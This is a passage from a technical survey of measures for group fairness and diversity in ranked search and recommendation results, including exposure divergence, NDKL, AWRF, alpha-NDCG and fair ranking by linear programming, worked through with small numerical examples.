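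GF = sum, over the ranks, of (chance that the reader stops there) × (1 − divergence between the groups' shares so far and the target)

If each relevant document has a one-half chance of satisfying the reader, the stopping chances for the four ranks are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. These add up to 0.94, which is the upper limit on GF for such a list. With the usual discount for exposure divergence, NDKL and AWRF, the scores are:

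| Measure | Fairer when | A, A, A, A | A, B, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure divergence | Lower | 1 | 0.010 |
| NDKL | Lower | 1 | 0.406 |
| AWRF | Higher | 0.689 | 0.998 |
| GF | Higher | 0.646 | 0.779 |

No order of four results scores better than A, B, B, A on any of these measures, so the differences in the last column do not reflect a fault that a system could correct.

Neither KL nor Jensen–Shannon divergence accounts for the natural order of groups such as income bands. Sakai and colleagues imagine a list of scholarship applicants in which 75% of the places should go to the lowest of four income groups and 25% to the next lowest. One system gives 25% of the places to the third group, and another gives that 25% to the richest. Both systems get the same score under Jensen–Shannon divergence.

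An ordinal distance rates the first system as fairer. One such distance multiplies the share of the list in the wrong group by the number of steps needed to move it, then divides by the largest possible number of steps. If a quarter of the list must move one step out of a possible three and the rest matches the target, the distance is 0.08. If that quarter must move two steps, it is 0.17. This measure suits ordered groups such as income or age bands, but not gender or region. With only two groups, every move is one step, so the measure can't distinguish near misses from far ones.

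GF can also show the direction of an imbalance between two groups. Sakai and colleagues calculate it once with a target of 100% for one group and once with a target of 100% for the other, then subtract one score from the other. By this measure, 18 of 21 systems that search for arguments leaned towards arguments in favour, and the other three leaned only slightly towards arguments against.

### What each target assumes

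A target of equal shares gives every group the same claim to attention, whatever its size.

A target based on relevant documents gives each relevant document the same claim to exposure. Geyik and colleagues connect this with equality of opportunity, because qualified candidates then have the same chance of appearing whatever their group. LinkedIn's target is the gender mix of the members who meet a recruiter's search criteria. Anyone who adopts this target takes as given both the definition of "qualified" and the history that determined who meets it.

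Using population shares as the target gives each person an equal claim to exposure, whether or not they are qualified or anyone has written about them. If the population is everyone in the candidate pool, the target corresponds to demographic parity, which, as Geyik and colleagues note, ignores qualifications. According to *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), Yang and Stoyanovich's approach assumes that the scores behind a ranking already contain bias, so someone who trusts the scores has less reason to adopt it.

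The TREC track set its target by averaging each group's share of the relevant articles with its share of world population for regions, and with an equal share for gender. Ekstrand and colleagues reasoned that matching the relevant articles alone would reward systems for reproducing Wikipedia's biases, while equal exposure would ignore real differences in how many articles are relevant. They call the average a compromise because nobody knows what the shares would be without those biases, though weighting the two parts equally is itself a judgment.

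To see how much the target matters, suppose that 80% of the relevant documents for a query come from group A and 20% from group B. The exposure divergences of two possible lists, in bits, are:

| Target for A and B | A, B, B, A | A, A, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, 50–50 | 0.010 | 0.347 |
| Shares of relevant documents, 80–20 | 0.215 | 0.005 |
| Average of the two, 65–35 | 0.026 | 0.118 |

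The first list is much fairer if the target is an equal share of exposure for each group, but the second is much fairer if the target is each group's share of the relevant documents. If a report gives a divergence without its target, readers can't tell which of these lists would score better.

### When group labels are missing

All these calculations require data on who belongs to which group, and that data is often incomplete. Ekstrand and colleagues report that 99.98% of biographies on Wikipedia have gender data, but only 74% of people in Wikidata, the database behind it, have a recorded country of citizenship. For single rankings, the track left out documents with no known group.

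Omitting unlabeled documents is safe only if labels are missing equally often for every group. If the document at rank three in the ranking A, B, B, A had no label, group A would appear to have 69% of the exposure, and the divergence would rise from 0.010 to 0.11 bits.

Evaluators can train a classifier to guess the labels, but counting its guesses gives a biased total even when most of them are right. Suppose 30 of 100 results are by women, and the classifier recognizes 90% of the women but also labels 20% of the men as women. It will count 27 women and 14 men as women, for a total of 41. An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct the estimated share of women: (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.30.

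This correction fails if the classifier makes different errors on search results than on the documents used to test it. That is likely, because a search engine selects documents that resemble the query. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* proposes running the same query on a second, labelled collection and estimating the error rates from the documents it returns. In tests on the TREC 2022 collection, this method gave better estimates than earlier methods across several attributes. It requires a labelled collection with enough documents on each query's subject. It also estimates only the make-up of a set of results and does not establish any one person's group.

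### Do the fairness measures agree with each other?

*Measuring Group Advantage* (Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner, 2021) proves that several popular measures agree if an advantaged group becomes steadily less likely to appear at each lower rank and a disadvantaged group steadily more likely. On average over many such rankings, rKL, rND, an exposure measure and a pairwise measure, which counts how often a member of one group ranks above a member of the other, all reach their best value at the same point. Skew is the exception, because it goes below zero when a group is underrepresented. Even under these conditions, the measures give different degrees of unfairness, particularly when one group is a large majority.

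The order A, B, B, A violates the assumption because A is both first and last. A ranks above B in two of the four mixed pairs, so the pairwise measure indicates perfect balance, but exposure divergence is 0.010 bits and NDKL is 0.41.

Raj and Ekstrand found much less agreement in data from real systems. They compared fairness measures on academic search systems from two years of TREC and on four book recommenders. Measures that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. The most consistent pair was expected exposure loss, which compares exposure over many rankings with what an ideal system would give, and AWRF with an equal target.

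Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because the comparison included both measures of equal exposure and measures of exposure in proportion to relevance. Two of the datasets had only four or five systems, so one reversed pair could change Kendall's tau considerably. Raj and Ekstrand dropped the prefix measures because missing labels and unusual cases made them unworkable. They recommend AWRF for single rankings because it accepts several groups, partial membership and different attention models, but they could not say which distance function it should use. The later version of their study, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (2022), adds a test of how sensitive the measures are to such settings.

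In *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) checked eleven measures against thirteen properties that a good measure might have. Most measures had only a few. The prefix measures, for instance, don't show which group is disadvantaged, and the ratio of two groups' exposure has no upper limit. The results were worst when a system ranks an entire population, such as all the applicants for a job. Most measures did have the properties that apply when a system retrieves a small part of a large collection, which is the usual situation in search.

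### Inequality within a group

A group can receive its full share of exposure while a few of its members receive all of it. Li and colleagues note that a single divergence value cannot show whether inequality is between groups or within them.

In the eight-document example, suppose a system answers every search with the same four documents, in the group order A, B, B, A, so that the other four never appear. A second system keeps the same group order but rotates the documents within each group, so that documents in the same group get equal exposure over time. The exposure divergence between groups is 0.010 bits for both systems. Comparing each document's exposure with an equal share for all eight gives 1.080 bits for the first system and 0.010 for the second. In the first system, 1.070 of the 1.080 bits come from inequality within the groups.

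This exact split is possible because KL divergence with an equal target belongs to the generalized entropy index, a family of inequality measures from welfare economics. Li and colleagues used the index to compare eight methods for making recommendations fairer to providers such as game publishers and breweries. On video game data, two of the methods left fairly similar total inequality (0.35 and 0.30). With the first method, most of it was within groups of providers that had catalogues of similar size, while with the second it was divided more evenly within and between those groups.

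How much of the inequality lies between groups depends on how the evaluator defines the groups. Using data from the game platform Steam, Li and colleagues grouped publishers in two ways, by how often people played their games and by catalogue size. For most methods, far more of the inequality lay between groups with the first grouping than with the second.

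## Mathematical reasons why the measures agree or diverge

NDCG, alpha-NDCG and exposure divergence can use the same rank weights, but NDCG combines them with each document's relevance, alpha-NDCG with its subtopics, and exposure divergence with its group. The scores are correlated only to the extent that relevance, subtopics and group are.

This is easiest to see when a system replaces the last document in a list. NDCG rises if the new document has a higher grade. Alpha-NDCG rises if the new document has a higher gain, usually because earlier documents have covered its subtopics less often. Exposure divergence falls if the new document comes from a group below its target share, as long as the change doesn't push that group too far above it. A new document that is better in all three respects must improve all three scores, but one that is better in only one respect can change just that score.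 For example, replacing the last document of list 2 with yA changes only alpha-NDCG, which rises from 0.713 to 0.893. Replacing the last document of list 1 with yB changes only exposure divergence, which falls from 1 to 0.347 bits.

Suppose the eight documents in the running example all have grade 3, and the collection also holds marginal documents of grade 1 and irrelevant ones. Two further lists then become possible:

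| | Documents | NDCG | Alpha-NDCG | Exposure divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | xA, yA, xA, yA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| List 2 | xA, xB, xB, xA | 1 | 0.713 | 0.010 |
| List 3 | xA, yB, xB, yA | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| List 4 | As list 3, but all marginal | 0.33 | 1 | 0.010 |
| List 5 | Irrelevant, in the order A, B, B, A | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |

Lists 1, 2 and 4 each score badly on one measure and perfectly or almost perfectly on the other two. List 4 has an alpha-NDCG of 1 because subtopic labels are yes or no, so a marginally relevant document counts as much as an excellent one. But if the labels are consistent, a list with an NDCG of 0 can't have a good alpha-NDCG, because an irrelevant document covers no subtopic.

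### Why the scores diverge

In the eight-document collection, each group wrote half of the documents on each subtopic, so subtopic and group are unrelated. Any list with subtopics in the order x, y, x, y has an alpha-NDCG of 1, but its groups can appear in any of 16 orders, with exposure divergence ranging from 0.010 to 1 bit. When subtopic and group are unrelated, better subtopic coverage doesn't show that fairness is better.

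Labels that partly overlap can be worse, because diversification may then take exposure away from a group. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a news page where the system puts an article on one story first and an article on a different story second, so the other authors who covered the first story get neither place. Suppose group B wrote half of the relevant articles, all on one story, while group A covered that story and three others. A four-article list with one article on each story has an alpha-NDCG of 1 but includes at most one article from B. If that article comes last, B gets 17% of the exposure, and if the system uses A's article on the shared story, B gets none.

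Exchanging equally relevant documents doesn't change NDCG, but it can change how much exposure each group gets. If all eight documents are equally relevant, a system can choose and order four of them in 1,680 ways, all with an NDCG of 1, while group A's share of exposure ranges from 0 to 100%. Near ties have a similar effect. Swapping two documents changes DCG by the difference in their weights times the difference in their relevance, but it changes each document's exposure by the difference in weights, however close their relevance. In the job-applicant example, swapping the lowest-ranked man with the highest-ranked woman reduces DCG by about 0.03% but reduces the divergence from equal exposure by more than a quarter, from 0.061 to 0.045 bits.

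Exposure divergence contains no term for relevance, which is why list 5 scores as well as list 3. A target based on relevant documents doesn't fix this, because it specifies each group's share of exposure but not which documents receive it. Suppose a list has documents from groups A and B in the order A, B, B, A, and only A's documents are relevant. Its exposure divergence from an equal target is 0.010 bits, although B's authors gain little from readers who find their documents useless. If the evaluator counts only exposure that goes to relevant documents, A has all of it and the divergence is 1 bit. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes measures of fairness to individual items that use exposure alone from those that also include relevance.

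The choice of target can also decide whether relevance and fairness appear to conflict. Das and Lease (2019), in *A Conceptual Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Search*, observe that a random sample of relevant documents tends to have the same mix of categories as the collection it came from. Suppose 80% of relevant documents come from group A, and irrelevant documents come equally from A and B. One system returns only relevant documents, and another returns relevant and irrelevant ones in equal numbers. If both systems ignore group when choosing documents and mix the groups evenly throughout the ranking, A gets 80% of the exposure from the first system and 65% from the second. The more relevant results are therefore fairer if the target for A is 80%, but less fair if the target is equal exposure.

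| System | Divergence from 50–50 (bits) | Divergence from 80–20 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All results relevant | 0.28 | 0 |
| Half of results relevant | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The more relevant system is less fair by the first target and fairer by the second, even though neither system has changed. A negative correlation between relevance and fairness may therefore come from the choice of target.

### Coverage and proportion

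NDCG and alpha-NDCG can conflict when users want different things. If 70% of users want subtopic x and 30% want y, and a document's grade is the share of users who want it, the ideal list for NDCG contains only documents on x. That list has an NDCG of 1 and an alpha-NDCG of 0.713, while the order x, y, x, y has an NDCG of 0.76 and an alpha-NDCG of 1.

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, trace this kind of conflict to the assumption that a person benefits from every result. NDCG reflects this assumption because it adds up the value of every document. But someone choosing a film for the evening needs only one, so each additional film of the same kind adds less to the value of the best option. In their model, each user wants exactly one type of item, and the system picks a set that maximizes the expected value of the few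 best items.

The variety in the best set depends on how quickly returns diminish. The table shows the mix that the best set approaches in this model as the list gets longer, when 80% of users want x and 20% want y.

| Value of an item of the type the user wants | Share of x | Share of y |
|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss | 50% | 50% |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 67% | 33% |
| Exponential distribution, in which high values are rare | 80% | 20% |
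| Heavy-tailed distribution (Pareto with exponent 2), in which a few items are extremely good | 94% | 6% |
| Any of these, if the user uses every item | 100% | 0% |

The best mix is proportional to demand only in the exponential case, because the expected value of the best item then grows with the logarithm of the number of items. If users find each item either satisfactory or not, a few items on x satisfy nearly everyone who wants x, and the best use of further places is to keep the two types equal in number.

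Alpha-NDCG resembles the hit-or-miss case. With alpha at 0.5, the gain halves with each repeat, so the score is highest when each document comes from the subtopic with the fewest documents so far. Suppose group A wrote 16 relevant documents, all on x, group B wrote four, all on y, and the target is 80–20. The order A, B, B, A then has an alpha-NDCG of 1 and an exposure divergence of 0.215 bits. The order A, A, A, B nearly meets the target, with a divergence of 0.005 bits, but its alpha-NDCG is 0.893. Which list is better therefore depends on the measure, even though the groups and subtopics divide the documents in the same way.

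Weighting the subtopics by demand would not remove this conflict. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, successive documents on x would have gains of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and those on y would have gains of 0.2, 0.1 and so on. After two documents on x, the next document on either subtopic would have a gain of 0.2, so the best list would have equal numbers of each from then on. Six documents in a list of ten would be on x, but only 51 in a list of a hundred.

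Alpha-NDCG also treats all groups alike. In the same collection, the rankings A, A, A, A and B, B, B, B both have an alpha-NDCG of 0.713, but their divergences from the 80–20 target are 0.32 and 2.32 bits. When Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues changed which side of an argument counted as the protected group and its target proportion, the alpha-NDCG scores of their constructed lists stayed the same. They conclude that alpha-NDCG is unsuitable if fairness means matching a group's share of the population. Exposure divergence treats the groups differently only when the evaluator sets unequal target shares.

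### When the measures agree

Alpha-NDCG and exposure divergence agree closely if groups and subtopics match one to one, the target is an equal share for each group, and every group has enough relevant documents to fill its places. Relevance should also be similar across groups, or NDCG will favour one of them. The table tests these conditions on four equally relevant documents, using the eight possible orders of groups A and B that start with A. Group A writes only about subtopic x, and group B only about subtopic y.

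| Order | Alpha-NDCG | Exposure divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, B, A | 1 | 0.010 |
| A, B, A, B | 1 | 0.021 |
| A, A, B, B | 0.969 | 0.055 |
| A, B, B, B | 0.949 | 0.035 |
| A, B, A, A | 0.949 | 0.195 |
| A, A, B, A | 0.917 | 0.288 |
| A, A, A, B | 0.893 | 0.347 |
| A, A, A, A | 0.713 | 1 |

Alpha-NDCG and evenness of exposure rank only one of the 28 pairs of orders oppositely, and alpha-NDCG ties on two others. The opposed pair is A, B, B, B and A, A, B, B. Exposure is more even in A, B, B, B because B's three lower places largely make up for A's first place, but alpha-NDCG is lower because the third document on y adds little. NDCG is 1 for every order, so it neither agrees nor disagrees with the other measures.

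The target can also be set to the share of users who want each subtopic. The mix that best meets this target then also maximizes the diversity measure only if that measure has logarithmic returns, as in Peng and colleagues' exponential case. Alpha-NDCG doesn't have logarithmic returns, so the best mixes match only when the target gives every subtopic an equal share.

If one group's documents tend to have higher relevance grades, sorting by grade ranks that group higher. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* acknowledges this problem for its own ideal, in which documents of the same grade get equal exposure and higher grades always come first. Where documents by underrepresented authors tend to have lower grades, that ideal gives those authors too little exposure, and the paper suggests choosing a different ideal.

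### How far intent-aware measures track group exposure

*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* also derives an algebraic link between diversity and group fairness. It uses rank-biased precision (RBP), a relevance measure which assumes that a fixed proportion of readers continue from each result to the next. The paper measures unfairness as the squared distance between the groups' exposure and their target exposure, which expands into three terms:

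squared distance = sum of exposure² − 2 × sum of (exposure × target) + sum of target²

The last term is fixed. The first measures disparity, or how concentrated exposure is, and the middle one measures how much exposure goes where the target assigns it. The intent-aware version of RBP is proportional to the sum in the middle term if subtopics are treated as groups, only exposure on relevant documents counts, and each subtopic's share of users equals its share of the relevant documents. The same holds for equally popular subtopics if the evaluator sets equal targets for them.

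Without the disparity term, however, a high intent-aware RBP score does not imply fair exposure. If the target is 80–20, the sum of exposure × target is 0.68 when the groups get exactly 80% and 20% of the exposure, but 0.80 when the first group gets everything. A system that maximized intent-aware RBP would therefore leave the smaller group out. Adding the other terms gives squared distances of 0 and 0.08, which ranks the two lists correctly. With a target of 50–50, the sum is 0.5 however the groups split the exposure. The paper points out that intent-aware measures omit disparity and that evaluators often add subtopic recall to them. It argues that the disparity term serves the same purpose as subtopic recall.

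The link also doesn't carry over to alpha-NDCG. *An Axiomatic Analysis of Diversity Evaluation Metrics* (Amigó, Spina and Carrillo-de-Albornoz, 2018) sets out ten properties that a diversity measure should have. Under the redundancy property, if two subtopics are equally important and the list has more documents on the first, adding a document on the second should raise the score more than adding another on the first. Intent-aware DCG and RBP don't satisfy this property because they give full credit to documents on subtopics already covered. Alpha-NDCG does satisfy it under the same conditions.

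### Fairness to users and to items

Wang and Joachims (2021), in *User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for Rankings in Two-Sided Markets*, ask whether a system that achieves one goal must achieve the others. A two-sided market here is a service such as a film site or a job board, which has users on one side and the providers of items on the other. Each user has an intent that the system can't observe, each item has some relevance to each intent, and groups of users differ in how common each intent is among them. The benefit to a user is the sum of exposure × relevance over the list. The paper defines the three goals as follows:

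- User fairness adds up a function of each user group's average benefit, weighted by the group's size. The function has diminishing returns, like a logarithm, so helping a badly served group counts for more.
- Item fairness requires each item group's average exposure to be proportional to its merit, such as its average relevance. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system picks the one with the greatest total benefit to users.
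- Diversity applies diminishing returns to the benefit that a single ranking gives to each intent, then averages over intents.

If merit is average relevance, item fairness holds exactly when exposure divergence is 0 and the target is each group's share of total relevance.

User fairness and diversity differ even if every user group has a single intent of its own. Suppose half of users want x and half want y. One system shows two documents on x in half of searches and two on y in the other half. A second system always shows one of each and varies the order. Both systems give the two groups the same average benefit, and the groups' exposure over many searches is also the same. But half of the first system's searches give the user nothing they want, so its diversity is lower.

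Wang and Joachims construct a market to show how the goals diverge. Intents 1, 2 and 3 account for 30%, 20% and 50% of users. Users with intent 1 or 2 form the first user group, and those with intent 3 form the second, so each group is half of the total. Each intent has three items from item group A with relevance 1 and three from item group B with relevance 0.9. Users look at only three positions in the ranking.

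| What the system maximizes | Items in the three places | Who gets no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit to users | Three from A on intent 3 | First user group; item group B |
| Item fairness | Items from A and B on intent 3 | First user group |
| User fairness | Items from A on intents 1 and 3 | Users with intent 2; item group B |
| Diversity | One from A on each intent | Item group B |

The diverse ranking serves every user, but it gives B no exposure even though B's items are only 10% less relevant. With yes-or-no labels, alpha-NDCG would score three items from B just as highly, so it would give no reason to either exclude B or include it.

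Diversity can also fail a user group. If only one position gets attention, the most diverse ranking always puts the same item there, and users who want something else get nothing. With suitable functions for diminishing returns and merit, each goal guarantees its own minimum: some benefit for every user group, some benefit for every item group, or the widest possible coverage of intents in each ranking. No goal guarantees the minimum of another.

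Pursuing one goal can also waste benefits that matter for another. In one example, the same item ordering is best for every user, but the merit rule requires the less relevant item to come first some of the time, so some users lose and none gain. Maximizing user fairness never wastes benefit among user groups in this way, although it may place an item below a less relevant one from the same item group.

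These proofs assume that the system knows how relevant every item is to every intent, that exposure depends only on rank, and that each user group, intent and item group could get some benefit. Biased relevance estimates would add another source of unfairness. The proofs show that failures can happen but do not estimate how often they occur.

In Wang and Joachims's test on 100 films, diversity and item fairness hardly affected each other. The test used genres as intents, grouped the films by the race of the lead actor, and invented the tastes of two user groups. The system repeatedly ranked random selections of 15 films. Maximizing diversity instead of total benefit raised the diversity score from 1.02 to 1.21 and reduced the benefit to users by 6%, but barely changed the violation of item fairness, from 0.186 to 0.185. Enforcing item fairness removed the violation and reduced the benefit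 by 0.6%, with diversity almost unchanged at 1.01. The paper also offers an algorithm that pursues all three goals, with diversity as the lowest priority.

### What a fair and relevant ranking should satisfy

Das and Lease approach the question from the other end, by listing properties that a good ranking should have:

- Fairness: the results represent different types of content, either equally or in proportion to their real-world frequency.
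- No exposure bias: one type of relevant document does not always appear before another, over any number of queries.
- Relevance: a more relevant document always appears above a less relevant one.
- Generalizability: the results are relevant and fairly represented at every cutoff.
- Authoritativeness: on some subjects, the system may deliberately favour one type of information to avoid misinformation.

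One fairness measure takes the KL divergence between the mix of groups in the results and a chosen target mix, then rescales it so that 1 is the fairest score. It counts documents without regard to rank, so a list can score well and still have exposure bias. For example, the rankings A, A, B, B and A, B, B, A get the same score, where A and B are the demographic groups of the results.

No ranking can always satisfy every property on the list. For the six job applicants, the relevance rule allows only one order, with every man above every woman, and the exposure bias rule forbids repeating that order. Equal representation at every cutoff is impossible because the first cutoff includes only one result. The authoritativeness rule conflicts with equal representation unless the evaluator changes the target for the subjects that rule applies to. The properties are more useful as a checklist for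 what each measure covers, since NDCG addresses only relevance, and exposure divergence addresses only fairness and part of exposure bias.

### One problem or two?

There is a good mathematical case for treating diversity and group fairness as one problem with different labels. When the target is equal exposure for every group, exposure divergence is the logarithm of the number of groups minus the Shannon entropy of their exposure. Shannon entropy is a standard diversity index, so minimizing the divergence maximizes this kind of diversity. Porcaro and colleagues similarly say that spreading a population evenly over groups, which they call egalitarian diversity, is identical to group fairness with equal representation. Das and Lease suggest that evaluators could adapt intent-aware measures by replacing subtopics with protected attributes. On this view, researchers can reuse existing diversification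 methods and need only the right labels and target.

Porcaro and colleagues nevertheless hold that diversity and fairness are different values. They cite Castillo's argument that fairness is about whether members of protected groups are effectively included, rather than whether various groups are present, so an evenly mixed list could still be unfair. They also describe kinds of diversity that come closer to fairness. Normative diversity measures departure from a norm, so if the stereotypical scientist is an old white man, increasing it means including more scientists who are not old white men. Another kind deliberately gives exposure to critical and disadvantaged voices, and both kinds require a judgment about who has been left out.

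The first view is right about the arithmetic when the targets are equal, and it justifies borrowing methods. The second better explains why people want the result, and the difference matters in practice when users' needs change. Amigó and colleagues require a diversity measure to have a saturation point, where one document has satisfied the user so fully that more on the same subtopic adds nothing, but a group's claim to exposure has no such point. If everyone who searched for "physicists" wanted particle physics, the results would not need to cover other fields, but women in particle physics would have the same claim to exposure as before.

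## What an ideal fair and relevant ranking looks like

When every group has plenty of equally good documents, a system can be fair without giving up any relevance. List 3 of the eight-document example (xA, yB, xB, yA) has an NDCG of 1, an alpha-NDCG of 1 and an exposure divergence of 0.010 bits, and no fixed list of four results gets closer to equal exposure. A system that varies the order can remove the last 0.010 by rotating through four versions of the list:

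| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 3 | xA | yB | xB | yA |
| Groups exchanged | xB | yA | xA | yB |
| Subtopics exchanged | yA | xB | yB | xA |
| Both exchanged | yB | xA | yA | xB |

Each type of document appears once at every rank, so the two groups get exactly equal exposure over many searches. If the system also alternates between the two documents of each type, all eight documents get equal exposure. Every version of the ranking has an NDCG and an alpha-NDCG of 1. Shuffling the eight documents at random would share exposure just as evenly, but only 34% of the shuffled lists would have an alpha-NDCG of 1.

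### When one group's documents have higher grades

Now suppose that group A has four documents with a gain of 3, group B has four with a gain of 2, and the system again shows four. Leaving subtopics aside, NDCG depends only on how much exposure A gets. Each unit of exposure earns 3 if it goes to A and 2 if it goes to B, while the ideal list earns 3 throughout. If exposure uses the same rank weights as NDCG, then:

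NDCG = (2 + A's share of exposure) / 3

The table shows the eight orders that give A at least half the exposure, with their divergences from two targets.

| Order | A's share | NDCG | Divergence from 50–50 (bits) | Divergence from 60–40 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.737 |
| A, A, A, B | 83.2% | 0.944 | 0.347 | 0.182 |
| A, A, B, A | 80.5% | 0.935 | 0.288 | 0.139 |
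| A, B, A, A | 75.4% | 0.918 | 0.195 | 0.076 |
| A, A, B, B | 63.7% | 0.879 | 0.055 | 0.004 |
| B, A, A, A | 61.0% | 0.870 | 0.035 | 0.0003 |
| A, B, A, B | 58.6% | 0.862 | 0.021 | 0.0006 |
| A, B, B, A | 55.9% | 0.853 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Any policy with equal exposure | 50% | 0.833 | 0 | 0.029 |

Exactly equal exposure always lowers NDCG by a sixth, because the formula gives 2.5 / 3 however the system equalizes exposure. Alternating between A, B, B, A and B, A, A, B has an expected NDCG of 0.833, and so does alternating between A, A, A, A and B, B, B, B.

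The 60–40 target gives each group its share of the total relevance, which is 12 to 8. By that standard, A, B, A, B is almost perfect. B, A, A, A is slightly better on both NDCG and divergence, even though three of its four documents come from A. An evaluator who wants equal exposure would prefer A, B, B, A. The ideal ranking depends on the target, even when everyone agrees on each document's relevance.

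### Finding the best fair ranking

Checking every order is easy with four results, but 20 documents have more than two quintillion orders. Singh and Joachims avoid the search by choosing probabilities instead of a single order. Their method has four steps:

1. Set up a matrix with a row for each document and a column for each rank. Each entry is the probability that the document appears at that rank, so every row and every column adds up to 1.
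2. Write the expected relevance of the results as the sum of probability × relevance × rank weight. This sum is linear in the probabilities, and so is each group's exposure, which means that a fairness rule can be a linear constraint.
3. Use standard linear programming software to find the matrix with the highest expected relevance that satisfies the constraint.
4. Split the matrix into a weighted average of fixed rankings, and show each user one of them, drawn with a probability equal to its weight. A theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that this is always possible. For N documents, at most (N − 1)² + 1 rankings are necessary.

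For the six job applicants, suppose the constraint is that men and women get equal exposure on average. One optimal matrix is:

| Applicant | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 | Rank 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, 0.77 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Man, 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Man, 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
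| Woman, 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best man and the best woman share the top two ranks, the next-best man and woman share ranks three and four, and so on. This lowers DCG for employers by only about 0.4%.

The system could implement this matrix by alternating men and women down the list, with a man first in half of searches and a woman first in the other half. The group at the top of each list then gets 57% of that list's exposure. The system could instead use the order man, woman, woman, man, woman, man in half of searches and swap the genders in the other half. The averages would not change, but the leading group's share of exposure in each list would fall to 54%. The linear program does not distinguish between these options, because its constraints apply only to averages.

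Singh and Joachims suggest using the searcher's identity to pick the ranking, so that someone who repeats a query sees the same order.

### Three fairness constraints

Singh and Joachims name their constraints after concepts from research on fair classification:

- Demographic parity gives each group the same average exposure per document, whatever the relevance of its documents.
- The disparate treatment constraint makes each group's average exposure proportional to its average relevance.
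- The disparate impact constraint makes each group's average clicks proportional to its average relevance. The model assumes that the chance of a click is exposure × relevance.

In the example with gains of 3 and 2, suppose that readers who look at a document from A click 60% of the time and those who look at one from B click 40% of the time. The constraints then require these splits between A and B:

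| Constraint | Exposure | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Disparate treatment | 60–40 | 69–31 |
| Disparate impact | 50–50 | 60–40 |

Under the disparate treatment constraint, A benefits twice from its relevance, since it gets more exposure and then more clicks for each unit of exposure. The disparate impact constraint has the same effect as demographic parity here only because all documents in a group are equally relevant. Singh and Joachims tested all three constraints on news articles from two sources. The disparate treatment constraint hardly changed the ranking, because exposure was already almost proportional to relevance. Demographic parity moved the second source's best article from rank five to rank one or two and reduced DCG the most. The disparate impact constraint fell between the other two.

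Demographic parity can substantially reduce DCG when relevance differs widely between groups. Singh and Joachims imagine six applicants in which the men have relevances of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and the women 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The constraint does not depend on relevance, so the optimal matrix stays the same, but it now lowers DCG by about 21%.

For those applicants, no ranking satisfies the disparate treatment constraint. The men's average relevance is about 40 times the women's, but placing all the men first gives them only 1.8 times as much exposure. Even ranking purely by relevance gives the women too much exposure by this standard. Singh and Joachims point out that adding documents from neither group makes a solution easier to find, because the system can put them between the two groups.

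The three constraints don't restrict how exposure is divided among a group's members. In the matrix above, the top man gets more than twice the exposure of the third man, although their relevance differs by 0.02. The method can treat each applicant as a group of one, which turns the disparate treatment constraint into a form of individual fairness.

### Expected exposure

*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* applies its principle to individual documents, so that for a given query, documents of equal relevance should get equal exposure on average. A system that always shows list 3 violates this principle. The first document gets an exposure of 1.000 in every search and the fourth gets 0.431, while four equally relevant documents get none. An equal split would give each of these documents 0.320.

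If exposure falls with every rank, a fixed list cannot give two equally relevant documents equal exposure, but a stochastic ranking can do so on average by varying their order between searches. For example, if 4 of 10 documents are relevant, 4! × 6! = 17,280 orders put all the relevant ones first. Choosing uniformly at random among these orders gives the relevant documents equal average exposure without lowering relevance in any search.

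*Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) calls the exposure from this kind of ideal policy target exposure. It distinguishes this from system exposure, which documents actually get, and random exposure, which they would get if the system shuffled everything. Random exposure is perfectly even but does not depend on relevance. Many stochastic systems have a randomness setting that ranges from a fixed list to a complete shuffle. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* found that more randomness made exposure more even but gave relevant documents less of it.

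A fixed list such as A, B, B, A can come closer to fairness between groups. But with four results and the usual discount, no division of the ranks gives each group exactly half of the total weight.

Averaging over searches can also hide imbalance within individual lists. A system that alternates between A, A, A, A and B, B, B, B gives the groups equal expected exposure, but every list it shows has a divergence of 1 bit. As with alternating lists of men and women, this may be fair to providers but not to subjects.

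### The Pareto frontier

The Pareto frontier is the set of rankings for which no score can be improved without worsening another. With the 50–50 target, all eight orders in the graded example's table are on the frontier for fixed lists. The other eight orders are not, because they swap A and B, which leaves divergence unchanged but lowers NDCG. With the 60–40 target, the orders A, B, A, B and A, B, B, A are no longer on the frontier because B, A, A, A is better on both scores.

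Stochastic policies can achieve trade-offs between those of the fixed lists. If the evaluator averages exposure over searches and aims for 50–50, the frontier becomes a continuous curve from an NDCG of 0.833 with no divergence to an NDCG of 1 with a divergence of 1 bit. Evaluators can score a system by its distance from such a curve. The best point on the curve depends on how much relevance the evaluator would give up for fairness.

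Melucci (2024), in *A model of the relationship between the variations of effectiveness and fairness*, shows how single swaps move a ranking along these two dimensions. Melucci's fairness index rises as the groups' shares of exposure become more equal. When a system swaps a document from the leading group with a lower one from the other group, the changes are:

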